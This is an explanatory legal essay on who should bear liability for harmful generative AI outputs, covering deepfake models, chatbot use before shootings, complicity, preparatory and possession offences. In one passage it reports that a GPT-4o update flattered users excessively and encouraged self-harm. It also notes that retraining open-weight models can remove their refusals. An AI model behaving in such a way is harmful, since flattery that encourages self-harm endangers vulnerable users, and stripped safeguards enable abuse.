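# Who should be liable for harmful AI outputs: training, weight release, prompting, generation or distribution

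## From training to distribution: the stages, the people and the kinds of liability

Generative AI models produce text, images, sound or video on request. Most of their output is lawful, but some of it breaks the law or helps someone break it, such as a fake nude picture of a real person or an answer that helps someone prepare an attack. Several people usually contribute to such an output, often without meeting, and lawmakers have to decide which of them should be liable for it and in what kind of court.

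The contributions come in a rough order, called the generation chain. In training, a developer runs a large body of data through a model and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the results are good. At weight release, the developer makes the weights available to others. A developer who keeps them private skips this stage and offers the model as a service. A user then types a request, called a prompt. The model generates a result, and someone may distribute it.

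| Stage | Who acts | What that person usually knows | What that person can still control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer | The data, the model's general abilities and its likely misuses, but no particular user or victim | The choice of data, the training against harmful requests, whether to go ahead |
| Weight release | Developer, or a website that hosts the files | That some people will misuse the model; sometimes an obvious purpose | The timing and terms of release; very little afterwards |
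| Prompting | User | The purpose of the request and the identity of any victim | Whether to ask |
| Generation | Operator of a service, or the user on a private machine | An operator can read the request and the result | An operator can block a result or close an account |
| Distribution | User, or anyone who receives the output | What the output shows, though perhaps not how it came about | Whether to pass it on |

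Real chains are more complicated, mainly because of adapters, who take somebody else's model and train it further. They return the model to the training stage after the developer has finished training it, and may then publish a version that behaves quite differently from the original. Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026), in *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, analysed such cases under German law, using hypothetical scenarios in which a user generates child sexual abuse material (CSAM). They conclude that when a third party has modified the model, liability for assisting the user falls mainly on whoever modified it last, because the original developer is further removed from the crime. Two public prosecutors and two legal scholars led the legal analysis, but courts could still interpret the German statutes differently.

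### Hosted services and open weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes developers' options for sharing a model, which range from allowing no outside use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to releasing weights that anyone can download. For liability, the biggest difference is between releasing downloadable weights and the other options.

Before a model's weights are released, its operator sees every request. OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that automated tools scan ChatGPT conversations, trained staff read the flagged ones, and the company bans users who break its rules and notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. An operator can also change the product. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged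 self-harm. OpenAI then restored the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this episode with OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have released a better one but could not have changed the copies already on other people's machines.

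A developer cannot recall a model after releasing its weights. It also cannot monitor use, notice patterns of abuse or trace a misuse to its source, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which was written with help from Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open models itself. Safeguards weaken too, because a user can switch off a filter that sits outside the model, and further training can make the model stop refusing harmful requests.

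Some control remains after a model's weights are released. Websites that host models can take them down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier for casual wrongdoers, but not for determined ones who kept or can find a copy. According to Tse and colleagues, the largest models need so much computing power that mostly well-resourced actors could retrain them for harm. Open release also has large benefits. Outside researchers can inspect an open model, organisations can run one without sending sensitive data elsewhere, and speakers of neglected languages can adapt one to their needs. A liability rule that deterred developers from open release would sacrifice these benefits.

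A court would also judge the developer's precautions as of the time of the download. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues argue that state-of-the-art safeguards must be in place when the user gains access to the model. This happens once with a standalone download but at every request with a hosted service, so the operator of a hosted service has to update its safeguards as techniques improve. Hosting can also add legal duties, because an operator who monitors the service learns about crimes on it and may then have to act. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues still advise providers to host their models, because a provider who learns of misuse can stop it.

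### Two running cases

In Case 1, a laboratory trains a general-purpose image model, one with many lawful uses, and releases its weights. An adapter tunes the model to make sexual images of real people. A website hosts the tuned version for anyone to download. A user downloads it and makes a fake intimate image of a colleague without the colleague's consent. A third person receives the image and posts it online. If the website also ran the model for its visitors, it would become an operator and could see each request.

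In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched two popular model-hosting sites and found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants intended to depict identifiable people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. The people depicted ranged from world-famous celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers, and in a closer analysis of 2,000 variants, 96% targeted women. The researchers judged the variants' purpose from names, tags and descriptions and generated no images, so the totals do not show how many variants people used to make sexual images. However, many of the labels suggested sexual use, which the sites' terms prohibited.

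In Case 2, a company runs a general-purpose chatbot as a hosted service. Someone planning a violent attack asks it factual questions that a student or novelist might also ask. The chatbot answers, and the attack takes place.

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. A year later, after prosecutors had read the suspect's ChatGPT logs, Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI. The company replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers available across public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*). In a civil suit over the same shooting, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

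How much the operator knew may prove decisive, but it can be unclear, as it was in the case of a mass shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account in June 2025, after its automated system flagged it and human reviewers examined it. In a letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that the reviewers did not find "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI did not go to the police, but she wrote that it would under its revised criteria. The company discovered only after the shooting that the attacker had used a second account.

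Survivors have since sued, alleging that OpenAI knew of the plan and made a "conscious decision" to keep quiet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). British Columbia's own suit goes further, alleging that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. These are claims in litigation, but OpenAI itself says its staff had reviewed the user's account and thought it bad enough to ban. Case 2 therefore has two versions, one in which nobody at the company noticed anything and one in which somebody did.

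### What a court would need to find

A crime normally has a conduct element and a fault element. The conduct element is what the accused person did, such as making an image or supplying a tool. An omission counts only if the person had a legal duty to act, which is why the lawyers in the shooting cases argue about a duty to warn. The fault element is the accused person's state of mind or failure to take proper care.

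Lawyers in English-speaking countries commonly distinguish four grades of fault, which the website in Case 1 can illustrate. Its owner acts with intention if they aim to help people make fake intimate images. They act with knowledge if they are aware that a particular model serves that purpose, even if their only aim is advertising revenue. They are reckless if they see a serious risk of such use and unreasonably take it. They are negligent if they fail to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken, perhaps by never checking what the site hosts. Definitions vary between countries, and the statute or case law for each crime determines which grade a prosecutor must prove.

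German law has a simpler division, between intentional and negligent acts, and punishes negligence only where a statute expressly provides for it. But it defines intention broadly. A person who foresees that a crime is possible and accepts that it may happen can have "conditional intent", which covers some of what an English lawyer would call recklessness. According to Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, terms of use that forbid making CSAM do not shield a provider from liability for assisting, and a prosecutor might even cite them as evidence that the provider foresaw the risk.

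Crimes also differ in how far events must have gone before someone is liable. Suppose the law forbids making the image in Case 1. The user has committed the completed crime once the image exists. If the user types the request and a filter blocks the result, the user may be guilty of an attempt, which generally requires a step beyond mere preparation. Downloading the tuned model with the colleague in mind is preparation, and is criminal only if the legislature has created a preparatory offence that covers it. A possession offence would apply even earlier, to simply having the model, usually because of what its holder might do with it.

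All of those describe the user's own crime. The adapter and the website can be liable through complicity, which means helping or encouraging someone else's crime and can be as serious as the crime itself. In Florida, a person who aids, abets or counsels a crime counts as a principal, as responsible as the perpetrator, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office (2026), in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. Uthmeier said there that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". Because ChatGPT is not a person, prosecutors would have to find the necessary fault in the company or its staff. In Germany, where companies cannot commit crimes, they would have to find it in an individual.

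Liability can be criminal, civil or regulatory. In a criminal case, the state seeks punishment and must prove guilt to a very high standard, which in common-law countries is beyond reasonable doubt. In a civil case, an injured person seeks compensation or a court order and ordinarily needs to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. Regulatory liability arises when a business breaches a duty that a public authority enforces, typically with fines or orders, and often before anyone has been harmed. Childlight's *Legal challenges in tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* (2025) describes one example, a standard under Australia's online safety regime that applies to both generative AI services and services that distribute models, with civil penalties for breach.

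The same events can give rise to several kinds of liability. Alongside the criminal investigation, Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026 and filed for an injunction in September (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). The suit rests on consumer-protection law (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*), so the state doesn't have to prove that anyone at the company helped a murderer. OpenAI has also asked a federal court to dismiss three of the private suits over the university shooting, partly on the ground that ChatGPT is not a product and so cannot be a defective one, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

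The kinds of liability also affect one another. If a company ignores a regulatory duty to assess risks, a prosecutor may use that failure as evidence of the company's state of mind.

### Influence early, culprits late

In Case 1 the user who made the image is plainly to blame, because they chose the victim and knew she had not consented. The third person who posted it also made a free choice. Few people would call it unjust if the law punished only these two, but such offenders are hard to reach. Hawkins and colleagues counted 15 million downloads. The number of offenders is smaller, since one person may download many models and never make anything unlawful, but the possible offenders are still numerous and scattered. Someone who runs a model at home leaves no record with any operator, and police often learn of the image only once it is circulating, when the colleague has already been harmed.

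The laboratory is easy to find, and it had more influence than anyone. One decision about training data or release affects every later copy of the model and everyone whom a user of those copies might target. But the laboratory is also the furthest removed from the harm to the colleague. Its staff have never heard of her, most people who use its model do nothing wrong, and at least two other people had to make their own choices before anyone harmed her. Criminal lawyers call such a harm remote, and they have long disagreed about when it is fair to punish someone for it.

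The adapter and the website fall between the laboratory and the users. There are fewer of them than there are users, and they are closer to the harm than the laboratory is. The chatbot company in Case 2 is unusual because it both trained the model and handled the conversation, so it had a developer's influence and at least the chance to see one person's plans.

Existing law applies mostly to the late stages. In an April 2025 review of five countries, Childlight found that UK law already covered making, possessing and sharing realistic AI-generated CSAM, and that an English court had sentenced a man who created some to 18 years in prison. The researchers found no case in Australia or New Zealand in which makers of AI software or holders of training data had been held criminally liable for such material.

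## Remote harms and preparation: how early the criminal law may intervene

Legal philosophers usually start with the harm principle, which John Stuart Mill set out in *On Liberty* (1859). Mill thought society may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. Joel Feinberg, in *Harm to Others* (1984), defended a weaker version for the criminal law. He argued that preventing harm to others is always a good reason to make something a crime, provided nothing else would work as well without greater drawbacks, but that there may be other good reasons.

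Harm is broader than physical injury. Von Hirsch (2014), in *Harm and Wrongdoing in Criminalisation Theory*, takes harm to include damage to the resources people need for a good life, such as mental integrity and a private sphere. A fake intimate image can therefore harm the colleague in Case 1 even if nobody touches her and she loses no money.

Almost anything people do can eventually lead to harm, so lawmakers also need a way to weigh that risk against the reasons for allowing the conduct. Andrew Simester and von Hirsch call the usual method the standard harms analysis in their book *Crimes, Harms, and Wrongs* (2011). *Prevention, Wrongdoing, and the Harm Principle's Breaking Point*, Ferzan's 2013 review of the book, sets out the steps. A legislator first considers how grave and how likely the harm is, then weighs this against the social value of the conduct and the freedom that a ban would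 take away. Finally, the legislator checks that the ban would not infringe rights such as privacy or free expression.

The value of conduct can justify considerable danger. *Prohibiting Remote Harms* (ten Voorde, 2014) gives the example of a parent who makes a child swim fully clothed in the deep end of a pool. The child could drown, but nobody would ban the lesson, because it teaches the child to survive a fall into water. In Case 1, this reasoning supports a ban on publishing the tuned model, which does serious harm and offers lawful users little they would miss. It gives much weaker support for banning the laboratory's original model, which has many lawful uses.

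Simester and von Hirsch were not satisfied with this method because it gives liberty no special weight. If a legislator treats freedom as just another factor to weigh, a grave enough harm can outweigh any amount of it, even when the person who loses the freedom has done nothing wrong.

### When the harm depends on someone else

A harm is remote when something further has to happen before it occurs. Von Hirsch distinguished three kinds of remote harm, which Duff and Marshall (2015) illustrate with everyday examples in *'Abstract Endangerment', Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*.

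Abstract endangerment covers conduct that is usually dangerous but may be harmless on a given occasion. A fixed alcohol limit for drivers also applies to the rare driver who is over the limit and still fit to drive. A ban on releasing image models without a safety test would likewise apply to a laboratory whose untested model happened to be safe.

In a mediating intervention, the harm depends on a later choice, usually another person's. For example, someone leaves a gun and ammunition in a parked car, and a thief breaks in, steals them and shoots somebody. Most of the generation chain has this structure, since a released model harms nobody until a user decides to misuse it.

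Accumulation differs from the other kinds of remote harm because each contribution is trivial and only the total does damage. A whole town's rubbish may poison a river, though one household's will not. If 200 websites host copies of the same abusive model, together they make it very easy to find, and closing one of them hardly changes that. The harm here also depends on what visitors do with their copies, so the kinds can overlap.

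Von Hirsch's main objection to the usual balancing, in *Extending the Harm Principle* (1996), is that the likelihood of a harm, however high, does not show that the earlier person can fairly be blamed for it when someone else must freely choose to do it. He called the requirement that blame be fairly assigned "fair imputation". To convict someone is to declare publicly that they did wrong, and a person who merely made another's crime more probable may have done no wrong. Simester and von Hirsch wrote that "people have a fundamental right to be treated as separate individuals", each answerable for their own acts. They regard this as a matter of principle, so in their view a legislator cannot override it simply because the expected victims are more numerous.

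In their view, imputation is fair mainly when there is "normative involvement", meaning that the earlier person in some way endorses or takes responsibility for the later choice. Urging someone to commit a crime or advising them how to do it counts, but doing something that others may imitate does not.

Simester and von Hirsch judge suppliers by what their product is mainly for. A car has a standard legitimate use, so a dealer who sells one has no part in the buyer's later crimes. A military flamethrower has no such use in civilian hands, so its supplier has in effect endorsed what it does. In borderline cases, they want the legislature to require proof that the supplier intended a criminal use.

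By this test, the laboratory in Case 1 resembles the car dealer, and the adapter resembles the supplier of flamethrowers. Some of the 35,000 variants that Hawkins and colleagues found would be borderline. A satirist or an abuser could use a model that imitates a politician's face, so a legislature that followed Simester and von Hirsch would punish its publisher only on proof of intent. The name and description the publisher gave the model would be obvious evidence of intent.

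Normative involvement depends on how far the earlier person's conduct supports the later person's harmful choice, rather than on foresight. Von Hirsch says the earlier person need not always intend the later harm, or even be aware of it. A website that uses sexual labels to advertise a model supports a harmful choice even if its owner never reads the labels. By the same logic, a laboratory that foresees some misuse and does what it can to discourage it gives no such support.

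Baker (2007), in *The moral limits of criminalizing remote harms*, proposes a version closer to the existing law of complicity. He considers a person normatively involved in someone else's crime when they knowingly assist it, intentionally encourage it, or underwrite it (roughly, give it their backing). He is arguing against the "broken windows" theory of policing, which holds that minor disorder invites serious crime. Under that theory, a city might punish begging on the ground that beggars signal to criminals that nobody is watching the area. Baker objects that this would hold beggars responsible for their unintended effects on strangers.

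A developer contributes more than a beggar does, because the model is the tool used to commit the crime. Under Baker's version, liability then depends largely on what it means to assist "knowingly". The website owner in Case 1 may know what a particular model is for, whereas the laboratory knows only that a few of its many users will do something terrible. If that knowledge were enough, every large manufacturer of kitchen knives or mobile phones would be knowingly assisting crimes, which suggests that the test should require more specific knowledge.

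### Ferzan's objection

Ferzan accepts that encouraging or equipping a criminal can make someone responsible for the crime, but she doubts that these are the only ways. In *United States v. Fountain* (1985), a prisoner supplied a knife to another inmate who meant to stab a guard. Ferzan asks why such a supplier should escape blame merely because he knew that the other man would kill the guard but did not intend it. She also borrows an example from the philosopher Michael Moore, who wrote that nobody has a moral privilege to send a jogger across Central Park at night to fetch a pack of cigarettes. A mugger who attacked the jogger would be acting freely, but the person who sent the jogger would still have taken a foolish risk with someone else's safety.

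Existing law, as she describes it, is inconsistent here. American rules on complicity generally protect a helper who knew about the crime but did not want it, but bans on possessing guns or drugs restrict people with no connection to any crime because of what others might do. For example, a careful gun owner who lives alone may have to give up a gun because somebody else might steal it.

Instead of looking for endorsement, Ferzan would ask more generally whether the person knowingly imposed an unjustifiable risk. Suppose a laboratory learns that its training data contains abuse images and leaves them in because removing them would briefly delay a product launch. The laboratory endorses nobody's crime, and its model has many lawful uses, so it might pass Simester and von Hirsch's product test. Ferzan would ask whether the laboratory had a good reason to leave the images in, and avoiding a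 short delay is a poor reason.

Ferzan's objection succeeds against any rule that gives the earlier person complete immunity. It is less helpful for deciding when punishment is right, and Ferzan admits that she has moved the problem without solving it. To decide whether a release was unjustifiable, a court has to weigh its benefits against its dangers, which is the balancing that von Hirsch wanted to restrain. A developer would also struggle to predict the verdict, because jurors would judge the value of the release after seeing a victim.

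Cornford (2013), in *Indirect Crimes*, takes a position between the two. He agrees with Ferzan that how we ought to act depends partly on what other people are likely to do. But he points out that this kind of liability makes one person's freedom to do valuable things depend on whether others obey their own moral duties. A researcher could lose the right to publish a useful model because strangers misused similar ones, and could do nothing to regain it. Cornford thinks this unfairness counts against some indirect crimes but by no means all.

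### Punishing harmful conduct or a broken rule

Some of this disagreement comes from treating the harm principle as a single idea. Edwards showed in *Harm Principles* that writers had used the name for many different principles. Duff and Marshall counted 24 in his article, but they need only two. Under the Harmful Conduct Principle, there is good reason to criminalise conduct that wrongfully causes harm or creates a danger of it. Under the Harm Prevention Principle, there is good reason to criminalise conduct if doing so will efficiently prevent harm, even if the conduct is not itself harmful.

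The difference shows in the case of a driver who is over the alcohol limit but knows, perhaps from tests, that she can still drive safely. She endangers nobody, so the Harmful Conduct Principle gives no reason to punish her. The Harm Prevention Principle may give one, because a fixed limit is easier to enforce and most drivers overestimate their ability. Yet it seems wrong to convict her of endangering people when she has not done so.

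Duff and Marshall's solution has two stages. The state first makes a regulation that reduces harm without unreasonably burdening anyone, including people who would have been safe without it. Citizens then have a duty to obey the regulation, and breaking it is wrong for that reason. The state may have good reason to make the breach a crime, but the crime is only breaking the rule, so a driver convicted of exceeding the limit should not receive a heavier sentence for being unfit to drive unless the prosecution has also proved unfitness.

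A legislature could treat developers in the same way. It might require a laboratory to test an image model before release and record the results. The prosecutor could then charge a laboratory with failing to test even if its model turned out to be harmless. If a user later made CSAM with the model, the laboratory's offence would still be failing to test, unless the prosecutor could prove a closer connection with the user's crime. A considerable advantage of this approach is that the court can punish the developer for its own failure without deciding whether to blame it for a stranger's choice.

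Ferzan would not accept all of this. She thinks that a driver who runs a red light at noon, with nobody in sight, does no wrong and should not be guilty of anything. In her view, a legislature may have to write a broad rule, but a court should not punish someone when it knows that the rule's purpose does not apply to them. Duff and Marshall would reply that people are entitled to rely on everyone else obeying the same rules. Their argument is more convincing for AI laboratories than for lone drivers, because a regulator cannot tell from outside which untested models are safe, and a large company can afford a test much more easily than a motorist can give up driving.

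Even if Duff and Marshall are right, their reason for using the criminal law is not conclusive. Germany handles many regulatory breaches through a separate system of administrative penalties, without treating the offender as a criminal, and a legislature might prefer a similar system for developers.

### From preparation to attempt

In most of the cases so far, someone else makes the later choice. A user who prepares their own crime may still decide against it, so punishing them early raises a different worry. Simester and von Hirsch say that when a state bans harmless conduct because the person may later give in to temptation, it treats an adult like a child who cannot be trusted to resist.

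Traditionally, criminal liability begins with an attempt. English law defines an attempt as an act that is "more than merely preparatory" to an offence, done with intent to commit it. English courts have sometimes drawn that line very late. In *R v Campbell* (1991), police arrested a man who was carrying an imitation gun and a threatening note just outside a post office. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for attempted robbery because he had not gone in.

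The Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, imposes liability for attempts earlier than United Kingdom law does. It requires a "substantial step" towards the crime that strongly corroborates the person's criminal purpose. Watching the intended scene or possessing equipment specially designed for the crime can be enough. According to *Desert and punishment for acts preparatory to the commission of a crime* (Ohana, 2007), Canada, Germany, France and Spain, like the United Kingdom, recognise an attempt only after preparation has ended, while Italy and many American states also include conspicuous acts of preparation that clearly reveal the person's intention.

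The user in Case 1 might be guilty of an attempt in one country but not in another. Suppose making the image is a crime, and he has downloaded the tuned model and collected photographs of his colleague. An English court would probably call this preparation. A court applying the Model Penal Code could find that he had taken a substantial step, because the model is a tool made for the purpose and the photographs show whom he had in mind.

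Legislatures can intervene before an attempt by creating a specific preparatory offence. Section 5 of the UK's *Terrorism Act 2006* is among the broadest. A person commits it by engaging in "any conduct in preparation" for acts of terrorism, intending to commit them or help someone else to do so. The prosecutor does not have to identify a particular planned attack, and the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. According to the Act's official notes, the older offences left a gap because attempt did not cover preparation, conspiracy required an agreement, and both required a specific planned offence.

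Because section 5 covers any conduct, it could apply to the person in Case 2 who asks a chatbot a factual question, if the planned attack amounts to terrorism. The student who asks the same question for an essay lacks the intention and so commits no offence. The chatbot company commits none either, and even an employee who read the conversation and did nothing would be outside the section without an intention to commit or assist terrorism. Section 5 therefore applies very early, but to few people other than the would-be attacker and deliberate helpers.

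Under this design, liability depends mainly on the accused person's intention. Ten Voorde describes the Dutch prosecution of a man known as Samir A., in whose flat police found items including batteries, fertiliser, Christmas lights and maps of public buildings. Recorded telephone calls showed that he wanted to carry out attacks. An appeal court acquitted him because his preparations were too primitive to threaten anyone. The Dutch Supreme Court disagreed in 2007, holding that the objects could serve his criminal purpose even though they were fairly harmless in themselves.

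Ten Voorde accepts that intention can help distinguish a criminal from an innocent person doing the same thing. But he worries that where the act is so ordinary that a court must infer the intention from almost nothing, the court may start to rely on the accused person's religion or politics. He would therefore require a stricter form of intent where the act itself looks innocent. For an offence that names no particular harm, he would generally not accept negligence or conditional intent, which both Dutch and German law recognise, as sufficient. Releasing a general-purpose model is lawful and common, so on this view foreseeing misuse should not be enough to make the release a crime.

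Ohana asks whether someone who has only prepared a crime deserves punishment. He examines a person who has formed an intention, made a plan and begun to gather what is needed to carry it out. That person is more blameworthy than someone who merely fantasises, but has not yet started the crime and may never do so. The plan may fail because the person has a change of heart, or only because a tool or victim is unavailable, and such luck makes preparation hard to compare with a completed crime. Ohana looks for exceptional conditions in which preparation may be wrong enough to punish. He considers how much the preparation advances the plan, whether the person has acquired specialised tools, whether an organisation is helping, and how serious the intended crime is.

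By these criteria, downloading a model made for abusing real people is worse than opening an account with an ordinary chatbot. Such a model is specialised, and getting it may be the hardest part of the plan. An ordinary account has so many other uses that opening one advances a criminal plan very little.

Ferzan and Larry Alexander take a stricter view. They would not punish anyone who can still prevent the harm by deciding not to cause it, even if the person already has the tools and the intention. But Ferzan distinguishes punishing such people from stopping them, and argues that someone who intends a crime and has begun to prepare it cannot complain if the police intervene. On this view, the police could seize the user's computer before a court could justly imprison him. Early punishment is even harder to justify when the law punishes possession without proof of intent, as Andrew Ashworth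 and Markus Dubber have argued.

A legislature can limit early liability by excusing people who try to undo what they did. Ten Voorde discusses a donor who gives money to a terrorist group, regrets it and tries to recover the money. He would allow a defence if the donor acted voluntarily and did something capable of preventing the harm. A user who deletes the tuned model before making anything with it could qualify fairly easily, but a developer who regrets releasing a model could not, at least not in the same way, because other people already have copies.

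### The case for acting early

The best argument for early intervention is that later punishment repairs little when a harm is grave, widespread or impossible to undo. If the police wait for a terrorist to begin an attack, they may arrive too late to save anyone. A victim of intimate-image abuse may win her case and still find the picture online years later.

Some writers would confine the criminal law to the last point at which it could effectively prevent the harm, normally shortly before the harm happens. For a developer who releases a model's weights, that point is the release itself, because it cannot be reversed. Years and several other people's choices may separate the release from the injury, but the developer will have no better opportunity to prevent it. An operator of a hosted model has many opportunities to intervene after launch, so this argument gives less reason to punish the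 operator at launch.

Baker would allow the state to override fairness to the individual where this is necessary to prevent extraordinarily grave harm. A model that gave ordinary criminals the means to kill thousands of people would be a strong candidate for this exception. One fake intimate image is a serious wrong, but it would probably not meet Baker's standard, and it is debatable whether many such wrongs together would.

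Necessity is also a demanding condition. If an order delaying the release would prevent the harm just as well, the state does not need to make the release a crime, although it may need criminal penalties for developers who defy the order. If equally capable models are already available for download, punishing one more developer may prevent almost no harm.

### One download and ten million

Widespread harm can come from a step that is almost always harmless. Suppose a laboratory releases the general-purpose image model in Case 1 and someone downloads it. The harm is that a fake intimate image of a real person appears online. The probabilities below are invented, and each assumes that the events above it have happened.

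| Event | Assumed probability | Chance that one download gets this far |
|---|---|---|
| The downloader wants a fake intimate image of a real person | 1 in 500 | 1 in 500 |
| The downloader goes ahead and tries to make one | 1 in 4 | 1 in 2,000 |
| The model produces a convincing image | 2 in 5 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Someone posts the image online | 1 in 4 | 1 in 20,000 |

The last figure, 1 in 20,000, is the product of the four probabilities, 1/500 × 1/4 × 2/5 × 1/4. A single download is therefore very unlikely to lead to the harm, but the expected number of cases from ten million downloads is 500. If making the image already counts as the harm, the expected number is 2,000. If the downloads are even roughly independent, the chance that none leads to a posted image is practically zero.

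These totals depend heavily on the assumed probabilities. Doubling all four raises the result 16-fold, to 8,000 posted images, while halving them lowers it to about 31. A legislator who has only rough guesses for each step should not put much trust in the total.

The calculation still shows that a laboratory cannot dismiss the danger by pointing out how rarely a download leads to abuse, because its one decision affects all ten million. It also helps a regulator compare precautions. A safeguard that halved the model's chance of producing a convincing image would prevent 250 of the 500 cases. A ban on the model might prevent far fewer than 500, since abusers could switch to another model. If nine in ten did so with equal success, the ban would prevent only 50.

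The calculation does not settle how much blame the laboratory and the adapter each deserve. Suppose that half of the people who download the adapter's tuned model want a fake intimate image of a real person, and that the other three probabilities stay the same. Each download then has a 1 in 80 chance of leading to a posted image, so 40,000 downloads produce the same expected total of 500. A legislator who looked only at expected harm would have to treat the laboratory and the adapter alike. Simester and von Hirsch would distinguish them because the adapter built a tool for abuse, and Ferzan would do so because the adapter had no good reason to take the risk.

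In *Whose Luck Is It Anyway?*, Duff gives another reason why probability cannot measure blame. He distinguishes attacks, in which a person intends to harm someone, from endangerment, in which the risk of harm is a side effect. An attack with little chance of success is still an attack. If nobody gets hurt, the attacker has failed, whereas a dangerous driver can be relieved. Duff would class an act as endangerment even if the person is certain it will cause harm, as long as the harm is only a side effect.

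The user who tries to humiliate a colleague with a fake image is therefore attacking her, even if the model will probably produce nothing usable. The laboratory is endangering people, even though it can be practically certain that some of them will suffer. Endangerment can be a serious crime when the risk is unreasonable. To judge whether the laboratory took an unreasonable risk, a court would need to know what the lawful downloads were worth and how cheaply the laboratory could have made the model harder to abuse.

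## Possession offences and the case against them

Legislatures have made it a crime to possess many things. In *Policing Possession* (2001), Markus Dubber counted 153 possession offences in New York alone. Besides drugs and guns, American states had banned the possession of burglars' tools, graffiti instruments, eavesdropping devices and, in Louisiana, undersized catfish. Possession offences appeal to police because they can arrest the holder before any attempt at a further crime, and often without evidence of a plan.

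### Control and knowledge

In general, a person possesses a thing if they control it and know they have it, even if they neither own nor touch it. Someone who keeps a gun in a locker across town possesses the gun. A traveller does not possess heroin that a stranger secretly put in her bag, at least until she finds it.

Courts have had more trouble with people who know they have something but are wrong about what it is. In *Warner* (1969), a man with a box of drugs said he thought it contained scent. The judges in the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, gave differing reasons, but they held roughly that a person who knowingly has a container also possesses its contents, unless the contents are wholly different from what the person thought and the person had no proper chance to look inside.

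English law is harsher about guns. In *Howells* (1977), the Court of Appeal held that a man was guilty even if he honestly believed that his revolver was an antique, which the law would have let him keep. In *Deyemi and Edwards*, it upheld the convictions of two men who said they had mistaken a stun gun for a torch. AI models could make such mistakes common, because a person can know which file they downloaded but have little idea what it can produce.

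Possession also fits awkwardly with the rule that the criminal law punishes conduct. Having a thing is a state of affairs, and in *Robinson v. California* (1962) the United States Supreme Court held that a state could not make drug addiction itself a crime. Legislatures usually address this by requiring that the person knowingly acquired the thing or kept it after having time to get rid of it. New York's version, which Dubber quotes, requires awareness of control "for a sufficient period to have been able to terminate it".

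That answer works well for someone who buys a gun and keeps it for a year, but badly for a passenger in a car with a gun under the seat. New York law presumed that everyone in the car possessed the gun, so the passenger would have to persuade a jury otherwise. According to Dubber, a passenger who grabbed the gun to fight off armed carjackers could plead self-defence to the shooting, but could still be guilty of possessing the gun without a licence.

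### What the prosecutor has to prove

Possession offences differ mainly in how much the prosecutor must prove about the holder's purpose. Simple possession requires no proof of purpose. Section 5 of the UK's Firearms Act 1968 bans possessing handguns and many other weapons without official authority, even if the holder never meant to shoot anyone. For most prohibited guns, the judge must impose at least five years in prison unless there are exceptional circumstances. A commentary in The Justice Gap objects that even a guilty plea does not bring the sentence below five years, although judges may reduce the minimum sentences of repeat burglars and drug suppliers who plead guilty.

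Other offences require possession with a further intent. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, for example, creates an offence of possessing a bladed article with intent to use unlawful violence. A cook carrying the same knife to work does not commit this offence. The prosecutor must prove what the accused planned to do, perhaps from messages or threats, but need not show that an attack had begun.

Section 57 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* falls between these two. It makes it an offence to possess any article in circumstances that give rise to a reasonable suspicion of a terrorist purpose. Possessing a kitchen timer could be an offence if it lay beside explosives and a list of targets. If the article was in the accused's home, the court may assume that the accused possessed it.

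The section gives the accused a defence if they "prove" that they had no terrorist purpose. Section 118 of the same Act makes this an evidential burden rather than a reverse burden of proof, as the Court of Appeal explained in *R v AY* (2010), a case about a similar defence. The accused needs only to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecutor must then disprove the defence beyond reasonable doubt. Someone who offers no evidence can still go to prison for up to 15 years because the circumstances looked suspicious.

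### Useful information

Section 58 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* covers information rather than articles. It makes it an offence to collect or possess a record of information likely to be useful to a terrorist and, since 2019, to view one online. The maximum sentence is again 15 years.

The House of Lords interpreted the section in *R v G; R v J* (2009). G, a prisoner with a mental illness, had collected such information and said he only wanted to "wind up" the prison officers. 5KBW's *R v G, R v J*, a note from the chambers of barristers who prosecuted J, reports that his laptop, iPod, phone and discs held several thousand pages of documents and several hundred hours of recordings, some with an express terrorist purpose. The judges held that the prosecutor must prove that the accused controlled the record, knew of it and knew what kind of information it contained, but does not have to prove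 a terrorist purpose.

An accused person with a reasonable excuse can still escape conviction, but the excuse must be objectively reasonable, and G's was not. Wanting the information for a bank robbery would not be a reasonable excuse either, although it would show that the accused was not a terrorist. After the ruling, J pleaded guilty to four offences.

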